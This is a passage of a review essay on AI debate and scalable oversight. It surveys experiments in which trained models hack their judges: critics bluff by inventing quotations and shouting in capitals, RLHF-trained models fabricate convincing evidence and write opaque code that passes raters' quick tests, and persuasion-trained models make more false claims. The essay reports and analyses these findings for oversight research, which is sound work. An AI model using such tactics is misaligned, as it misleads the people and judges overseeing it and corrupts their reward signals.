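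The estimator's loss on each subclaim was (y − p)², where p is its stated probability and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. It could always limit the loss to 0.25 by answering 0.5. In the printed transcript, from a 3-billion-parameter version, the estimator's guesses stayed close to 0.5 at every level, although it could read the story. The prover's subclaims in that transcript had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

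The measurements suggest that the models hardly learned at all, although the paper's abstract says that the agents converged on degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and the measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original model's remained almost flat. Guan and Hou observe that a prover with frozen weights would probably have done about as well. They updated the prover once every five iterations, for at most 100 iterations, so it received no more than 20 updates.

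Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and doesn't come from the models' size. They have a point, since a proof about optimal play doesn't show that training will find it, and a prover can't learn from an estimator whose errors are mostly noise. But an experiment in which the models learned nothing can't show that a capable model would fail too. Arnesen and colleagues' debater also had 8 billion parameters and did learn, after extensive training on debate transcripts and with the easier task of writing ordinary speeches.

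The experiment also provides little evidence about superficial cues, because the rewards came from comparing the estimator's probabilities with the stronger model's rulings, and neither player had a judge to persuade. Guan and Hou included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the protocol's main promise remains untested.

### Why the results differ

In an October 2026 review of this work, Carro and colleagues call debate a promising way to train models but consider the exploitation of judges an open problem. The four experiments in which debaters tried to persuade a judge differ in so many ways that comparing any two of them cannot isolate the effect of a single difference.

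| Experiment | Who chooses the answers | Who attacks whom | Last word | Judge | Effect of training debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | Experimenter | Neither sees the other's case | Nobody | Claude 2, without the story | Little effect on a given judge |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Experimenter | Each attacks the other | Nobody (simultaneous speeches) | GPT-4-Turbo, without the story | More accurate verdicts |
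| Qwen3-30B experiment | Proposer | Critic attacks the solution | Critic | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | Better solutions, worse verdicts |
| Kenton and colleagues | Proposer | Critic attacks the solution | Critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Better solutions, steadier verdicts than without a critic |

The two mathematics experiments are the easiest to compare. In both, the proposer chose its answer, the critic gained only by attacking it, and the critic spoke last, so these features can't explain why the judge got worse in one experiment but not the other. The difference in word limits probably explains it. The Qwen critic had several hundred words for each speech, while Kenton and colleagues' critic had at most 150. When they removed the limit but kept the same model and judge, their critic also came to dominate the game. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for any other difference between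 the experiments, but it comes from preliminary runs for which they give no figures.

Verdicts also held up better with a stronger judge in both groups' experiments. But in the Qwen experiment, even a judge that was nearly perfect initially came to reject more correct solutions, so a stronger judge seems to slow the decline without stopping it. Kenton and colleagues also stress that their model still had much to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions, whereas Qwen3-30B had little. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find and can improve mainly by bluffing. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training the same model on both an easy and a hard set of problems. Nor has anyone repeated the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit.

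Several things could explain the good result of Arnesen and colleagues. Both of their debaters could use the same tricks, so superficial cues would tend to cancel out, while in the mathematics experiments only one side could gain from calling the other's work hopeless. Their debaters also had an unusually good way to win honestly, because the judge knew nothing about the story and could trust the marked quotations. Finally, they trained for only two rounds, and a short run may end while the judge's verdicts still mostly reward good arguments. The Qwen judge's sharpest decline came after the first 50 steps, and Kenton and colleagues' proposer became more accurate at first, then less accurate.

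There is less evidence on the effect of speaking last. The Qwen researchers attribute the critic's habits partly to its closing position. They suggest simultaneous closing speeches, or penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, but have not reported testing either. Kenton and colleagues let the proposer reply and speak last. This made no difference with their standard judge in early runs, perhaps because the verdicts were already reliable, but it helped when they deliberately weakened the judge.

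These experiments also lack a symmetrical format for open questions, in which each debater proposes a solution and criticises the other's. This would give both the same opportunities to bluster. The Qwen researchers tried such a format before training and found that two copies of the same model often produce essentially the same solution, then either agree or argue about trivial details. Assigning them different answers makes them disagree, but it also forces one of them to defend an answer it might label false if asked.

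## Training models to win over human audiences and raters

A debater trained against a language-model judge may learn tricks that work only on language models. People might see through some of these tricks, but they also miss errors that a model would catch. In three studies, researchers trained or selected models to persuade either people or models standing in for them. None of the studies had an opponent who could respond, so they show what one-sided persuasion rewards, as consultancy studies do with a model judge.

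### Selecting replies that change opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) describes three experiments in which 19 language models tried to change the political opinions of adults in the United Kingdom. The experiments had 76,977 participants, counting some people more than once, and covered 707 political issues. One issue was whether the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

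Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers then built a *reward model*, a model that scores outputs in place of a human judge. They cut 56,283 conversations from the first experiment into partial transcripts, one ending after each turn, and fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from each partial transcript how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In the later experiments, the speaking model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. This is best-of-N sampling, although Hackenburg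 and colleagues count it as post-training.

| What the researchers changed | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Added the reward model to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model | 3.0 (from 5.9 to 9.0) |
| Added the reward model to two Llama models, small and large | 2.3 |
| Added the reward model to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned the Llama models on 9,270 persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
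| Told models to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 (from 8.3 to 10.6) |
| Gave models personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Used a model with ten times the pre-training compute | 1.6 |

A 51% gain made the small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Using the reward model to choose among candidate replies helped the commercial models less, perhaps because their candidates were more alike.

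Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing, worked less well than the simple instruction to be persuasive. The audience therefore rewarded what at least looked like substance, unlike the judges in the mathematics experiments, who gave in to a critic's harsh language.

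### More claims and more false ones

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, the models' counts and ratings correlated closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (0.87 and 0.84).

Instructions that led models to make more claims also made the models more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested.

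Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50 for accuracy, which the researchers counted as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When instructed to rely on facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points but had no clear effect on the commercial models' accuracy.

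The researchers also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be the most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6 overall, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation rather than one, but also about 16 accurate claims rather than five.

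The number of claims explains the instructions' success better than the reward model's. With the Llama models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, these would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point rise in persuasion.

Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how much they felt they had learned. The reward model raised this rating by 3.3 points. Across the different instructions, each additional point was associated with 0.40 points more persuasion, so the higher rating could account for about 1.3 points of the gain in persuasion. Both calculations are rough, because they apply a relationship found by comparing instructions to a choice among replies. But they suggest that the reward model favored replies that felt informative more than replies that contained more facts.

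### Whether the number of claims is a cue

A reply full of specific facts seems to give careful readers what they need to evaluate its claims, and it encourages persuasion by the central route. But the number of facts can also be a superficial cue, like the number of arguments in Chaiken's experiments or the length of a model's explanation.

The instruction to use facts also told models to cite specific studies and expert opinions, and to present information "clearly and authoritatively". If participants don't look up the studies, a citation can work as an appeal to authority, so the instruction's success isn't due only to the facts.

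If participants were persuaded only by the number of claims, the models that made the most claims should have been the most persuasive. The third experiment allows a rough test of this. In each cell of the table, the second figure is for the instruction to use facts and the first is for all other instructions.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
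| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Grok-3 made the most claims under both kinds of instructions, but GPT-4.5 was more persuasive under both. When the instructions called for facts, GPT-4.5 gained 0.36 points of persuasion per additional claim and Grok-3 gained 0.13. The number of claims alone doesn't predict these results. It could still matter if people stop being impressed after about 20 claims, and the models also differ in ways unrelated to facts.

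Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conditions by their numbers of total and inaccurate claims. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with only 0.01 points more. If only the number of claims mattered to people, both kinds would have had the same effect. Perhaps inaccurate claims tend to sound less plausible or fit the argument less well. But the models that made more inaccurate claims may have been less persuasive for other reasons, and the difference between accurate and inaccurate claims was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

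In one condition, the researchers told the large Llama model to use fabricated information. This lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 points compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, and did not reliably change how persuasive it was. They take this as some evidence that false claims are a by-product of trying to persuade, not the reason the persuasion works. But because accuracy changed so little, the test is weak evidence about whether participants could tell true claims from false ones.

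GPT-4o's effect also lasted, with 36% to 42% of it remaining a month later in the first experiment. That persistence doesn't show that people weighed the arguments. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions last longer when they come from careful thought, but Kumkale and colleagues found that the effect of a credible source can last too.

The results make it unlikely that participants responded only to the number of claims, but they don't show how much of the effect came from weighing the claims and how much from being impressed by them. A better test would keep the number of claims the same and vary how well they support the conclusion, as the 1981 exam experiment did.

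Even if every participant weighed every claim, accuracy could still have fallen, because people can weigh a claim without checking it. Participants might have searched online, but the procedure did not ask them to, and few people could check 20 claims during a short conversation. As with the students in the exam experiment, careful thought gave them little protection against an invented statistic.

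Accuracy is also only a partial measure of argument quality, because a model can mislead with true facts by leaving out the ones that favour the other side. Most political questions have no agreed answer, so the experiments can't show whether participants ended up with better opinions. An opponent could supply the missing facts and challenge false claims, but one limited to 150 words, like the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained, would struggle to answer seven of them.

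### Raters with the evidence but little time

An earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used questions with known answers and gave raters a way to check the models' answers. It trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

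Asking people to rate every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used stand-ins. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected on arguments about such passages. They trained another on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. For programming, a pilot study showed that people usually judged a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

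They then had people rate outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. For the reading task, they hired 35 experienced readers, who could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which is too much to read in that time. For programming, they recruited ten students, who had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Raters were paid more for correct verdicts.

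| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the rise in human judges' approval is judge hacking. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. In the first row, raters choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

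Raters put at least as much effort into evaluating the model's outputs after it was trained. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. In the earlier model of debate, this result corresponds to a fall in w, the judge's sensitivity to quality, without any visible drop in elaboration.

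#### What the trained models did differently

Before training, the reading model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, or supported its answer with irrelevant made-up evidence. After training, it argued consistently and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case it invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. Marking genuine quotations, as in the debates about hidden stories, would have exposed invented passages.

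The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, but it passed every test the rater wrote. The untrained model's program contained an error that was easy to find.

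Consistent arguments and programs that pass their tests are normally better than those that don't. The training strengthened these signs of quality, which raters had time to look for, but hardly improved the quality itself. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few outputs by hand could be misled in the same way.

Automatic detection did not help much either. A detector that reads a model's internal activations did little better than chance on the outputs of the models trained here, although an earlier version had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a model deliberately trained to write them.

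#### How far the result extends

One objection to the programming reward is that it was given for passing two simple tests, so it's unsurprising that the model learned to pass simple tests and little else. Wen and colleagues reply that the reward closely resembled human judgment. Its correlation with their raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between the raters' verdicts and the truth. The reward is therefore a reasonable stand-in for one hurried rater, but a large group of raters who each wrote different tests would be harder to exploit.

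The reading results don't depend on this argument, because both reward models learned from real human judgments. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers, and those models became more accurate and their errors misled raters far less often. The flawed rewards, rather than the training method, were probably the cause of the misleading errors.

The models were small even for 2024, which may have made the result worse. Kenton and colleagues' proposer improved at mathematics before it started using tricks, but a model that can't get much better at a task can gain only by using tricks. More capable models might therefore gain more by honest means at first, though their remaining errors would also be harder for a hurried rater to find.

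### Competing without rebuttal

Hackenburg's participants and Wen's raters each dealt with a single speaker. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete for an audience in three simulated settings, writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, or social media posts about news events. They told the models to stay truthful.

The audience was also a language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people. It chose the message it preferred from each pair, without seeing the product description, candidate biography or news article the messages were based on. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the version shown below, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked each message against its source for misleading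 claims.

| Setting | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and found that undesirable behaviour increased in nine of ten cases. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. Some of the increases are large in relative terms but involve few messages. The reported 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts was an increase from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. The share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose by 40%, from about nine pitches to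 13, while its win rate hardly changed.

The false claims also seem to have done little to win over the audience. Llama's win rate in sales rose almost 6 points above an even split, while the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose by only 0.3 points. Most of the gain must have come from other changes in the pitches. In one social media post, a trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. The higher number probably didn't attract many more readers. As in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some of the inaccuracy looks like a by-product of training for persuasion.

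A simulated audience may differ from a real one, and El and Zou compared the two only on Llama's sales pitches. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated audience did, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. The test doesn't show that people would have believed the false claims, because few of the pitches contained any.

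The competitors in these experiments could not respond to each other's messages. Each could only try to write the more appealing one, so competition did not do what it is supposed to do in debate. The setup resembles the paired comparison of solutions that sped up judge hacking in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

One of the trained models wrote that a watch case was made of soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A rival allowed to reply could have pointed this out, but the audience couldn't see the description, so it would have had to decide which seller to believe.

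## Experiments that vary the judge's effort, ability and access to evidence

An audience choosing between two watch sellers could think harder about their claims, learn more about watches, ask to see the product description, or rely on what it already believes. Researchers have varied all four of these factors in judges, though rarely one at a time. The psychology of persuasion doesn't predict whether careful judges will reach correct verdicts, but debate experiments on questions with known answers can test that.

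### A judge that thinks less

Kenton and colleagues repeated their mathematics training with a weakened judge. They used the same judge model but turned off its private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems on its own. They expected this judge to depend more on the debate and therefore gain more from extra speeches.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit the weakened judge sooner than the original one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, and letting the proposer rebut the critic slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the proposer became almost as accurate as one trained with the original judge and a critic. The weakened judge's verdicts started out less accurate than the original judge's but got worse at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter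 more than the starting accuracy. This is consistent with the proposer learning only from differences in reward.

The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. It used bold type and capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. Almost all of the critic's valid objections were about copying mistakes. When the proposer could reply, it also used capitals and accused the critic. The judge then seemed to focus on the mathematics again, though its answers stayed short.

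The rebuttal may have helped because the proposer exposed the critic's bluffs, which the judge could confirm by rereading the solution. Alternatively, the proposer's emphatic language may have offset the critic's, just as equal cues offset each other in the earlier model. The judge paid attention to the mathematics again, which favours the first explanation, but the rebuttals contained both arguments and bluster, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

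In another run with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues told both players to mislead it. The proposer again learned to ignore the instruction, but the critic kept claiming arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge kept accepting these claims. The judge's verdicts were worse than under the ordinary instructions, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same.

These experiments come closest to varying a model judge's effort, but they also varied its ability. A mathematician in a hurry is a different kind of judge from a beginner with plenty of time, but effort and ability are harder to separate in a language model that does much of its calculation by writing it out. If it can't write out its reasoning, it may be unable to check a step at all.

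Another way to add effort is to ask the same judge several times. In the hidden-story debates of Khan and colleagues, taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In consultancy, extra votes lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point. Majority voting removes random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge to imitate the written reasoning of human judges, and it became less accurate. Fine-tuning it on the correct answers alone made it more accurate.

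### When people stop paying attention

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judges were people who could not read the story under dispute. After each round, they decided whether to continue or give a verdict. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they had chosen to continue. An extra round was worth its cost if it raised p from 80% to 83%. The judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score and competed only for places on a leaderboard.

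The researchers looked for causes in about two dozen debates between people in which the judge chose the wrong answer. Some debates had several:

- In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater.
- In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.
- In 13%, the judge had relied on superficial aspects of the honest debater's behaviour.
- In 8%, rhetoric or style had persuaded the judge.

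Inattention therefore seems to have caused more errors than style did. But the sample is small, and the debaters had not been trained for thousands of rounds against the same judge. The researchers suggest making judges wait at least one more round before deciding, both after the opening speeches and after they change their minds, a rule that a developer could impose on any judge.

### When the critic is better than the judge

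Elasky and colleagues paired debater models with weaker judges from the same model families. The critic was free to agree with the solution. The table combines their results on programming and logic puzzles with the mathematics results from their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the scores for right and wrong solutions, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
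|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
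| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Debate was reliably better than consultancy in five of the eight rows. In four rows, it was at least 5 points better than showing the judge only the solution. For gpt-oss on mathematics, debate beat consultancy only because the proposer's defence of its own work made the judge worse.

A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges who split their verdicts more evenly between "right" and "wrong". Elasky and colleagues replied that, in the five rows where debate helped, plain accuracy also rose by 2.5 to 11 points, and the average of the accuracy on right solutions and the accuracy on wrong ones rose by 6 to 14 points.

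The judges' skill at solving the problems doesn't explain which of them gained from debate. Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 solved only 13% and 29% of the logic puzzles by themselves but gained a lot from debate. The gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B judges solved 59% and 52% of the programming problems and gained nothing. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checks what the critic says. In the two programming pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

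The study measured checking by reviewing transcripts that ended in a correct verdict and recording whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. In the three programming and logic pairings that gained from debate, it was at least 88% in both formats. Adding a critic therefore seems to have made the weaker judges reason less, as they summarised the disagreement instead of resolving it.

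The post proposes that a judge verifies arguments only above a certain level of ability, which depends on the task. The judges below that level also made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. The programming results fit this idea, because the judge that gained also solved the most problems (65%). But in each of the five programming and logic pairings, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

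Even judges that benefited may mostly have followed the critic. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which accounts for part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges largely trusted a critic that was better at the task instead of checking its claims. The high rates of checking don't rule this out, because they were measured only on correct verdicts.

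A judge that follows the critic is about as accurate as the critic, so it does well while the critic is honest. These experiments used critics that had not been trained to win. Training critics to win led the Llama judge to reject more and more correct solutions. Testing judges and critics before training can therefore show that debate is worth trying, but not that the judge will stay reliable.

Khan and colleagues also showed the same hidden-story transcripts to several judge models. Stronger models were more accurate after debates but hardly more accurate after consultancies, where even a strong judge can't see a quotation that the consultant has left out. GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate when debates ran beyond two rounds, but GPT-4-Turbo did not.

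*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Judges with higher general ability did better, while the debaters' ability made no difference. This is weaker evidence that capable judges weigh arguments well, because more capable models may also know more of the answers before the debate.

### A critic rewarded for the truth

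A critic may correctly identify a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge. To study this, Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and used the correct answers to reward the critic. In one version, they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly itself. In the other, they rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to argue for correct solutions as well as against wrong ones.

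The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well, but it learned to convince the judge only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have changed its first assessment too rarely, or that its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from. Taking more votes would help only with the noise. The researchers have not yet investigated the cause.

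The task may be partly to blame. Faulty reasoning can still lead to the right answer, so a judge that sees a mistake must solve the problem to find out whether the answer is wrong. This removes much of the advantage of narrowing a debate to one disputed step.

In ordinary debate training, a critic can also earn a reward by bluffing. If it is hard to learn to convince the judge of the truth even when only correct verdicts are rewarded, ordinary training gives the critic little incentive to learn it.

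### Evidence that the judge can check

The best results with human judges come from debates in which every genuine quotation was marked. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people to judge these debates and kept 21, based on how often the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They did not select for accuracy because it would be unknown if the method were used on questions without an answer key.

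On 47 questions about stories they couldn't read, these judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Other people who could read the full story scored 89% on a somewhat less carefully filtered set of questions. Khan and colleagues also tried discarding debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence. That left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. A developer could use only the confident verdicts as rewards, though easier questions would then dominate the training.

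Combining several human judges' verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debates to between 95% and 98%. The verdicts could come from different debates, so the gain may come from averaging out either the judges' mistakes or the debaters' mistakes.

Khan and colleagues also examined every wrong verdict. In 74% of those after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of those after debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and in 25% an inattentive judge contributed to the error. So accuracy depended more on what evidence the judge received than on how carefully the judge read it. Letting the judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to their accuracy.

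*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used people as debaters, many of them from a university debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 as the speaker, there was no reliable difference between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. As a dishonest consultant, it fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants defending a wrong answer.

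The human consultants did this while revealing more of the story than the debaters did (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%). A large amount of genuine evidence gives little protection when one interested party selects all of it. One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began, and the group of participants changed during that time.

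#### Choosing what to check

In another experiment, from 2026, the judge had to decide what to verify, a choice that marks on quotations make unnecessary. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated questions about fictional countries, using page-long descriptions that the judge couldn't see. The judge could ask another model whether the description supported particular statements, and that model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

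| Judge | No checks | One check | Two checks | Five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse with a few checks. The larger judge often chose to check a statement by the honest debater that was true in substance but not in every detail. In one debate, it checked whether a penalty had been paid without dispute. The description recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, but the model answered "no", which undermined an honest argument. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took this as support for the dishonest case. Users of AI search seem to make a similar mistake when they favour answers with irrelevant citations.

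The experiment is too artificial to show how common this problem is. The larger judge was right 98% of the time without seeing the facts, so something else must have revealed the honest side, perhaps more specific claims. Many of the errors came from the model that answered the questions. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, but a judge with an error rate of 1.9% would also make none about half the time. Many checks probably undo the harm that a few can cause, but it is unclear whether they are better than none.

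### What the judge already believes

Most of these judges had no opinion about the question beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease, with GPT-4o as debater and consultant. The judges gave a verdict before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

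| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both became about 7 points more accurate after debates. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so debate's final lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. The lead among sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither was the difference between the two groups' leads (p = 0.13).

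The groups were about equally accurate before any argument, so grouping people by their general outlook did not separate those who were wrong from those who were right. For example, a person who believes masks work may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The experiment is therefore a limited test of whether debate can overcome a false belief.

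Comparing judges by their confidence in their first answer is a more direct test. After a debate, 62% of judges who started out wrong with low confidence switched to the right answer, compared with 33% of those who started out wrong with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 42% of the confidently wrong judges, but the difference from debate could easily be due to chance. Debate more clearly helped judges keep correct answers. Among confident judges who started out right, 13% switched to a wrong answer after a debate, compared with 27% after a consultancy.

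Carro and colleagues likewise found that judges who started with less confidence gained more from debate. This is partly expected, because people who are unsure are usually wrong more often and so have more room to improve. In the same experiments, people corrected their judgments through debate but weaker AI models did not.

Language models aren't good stand-ins for people with strong opinions. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. It judged up to 78.5% of debates correctly, compared with 70.1% for the judges themselves, and agreed with the person it was imitating 66% of the time. Two judges with those accuracies would agree about 61% of the time if their mistakes were independent, so the imitation added little to the agreement.

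### Twenty minutes of research

A judge may also form a belief because of the AI system under evaluation. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) told 106 freelancers that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always correct. The participants answered questions on surgery, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban, first alone and then after reading GPT-4's answer. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes, and half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

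The participants gave the right final answer 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers. Doing research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

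Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Some of the rise could also be sound reasoning. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time. If the research finds no problem, the chance that the answer is right rises to 81%. A careful researcher would then become more confident in every wrong answer that the research failed to expose. The participants gained less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, so their research was of some use.

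Twenty minutes of effort did not make up for a lack of knowledge, so there is a limit to how much motivation alone can improve a judge. This is also a problem for training, because a judge who accepts every answer rewards them all equally.

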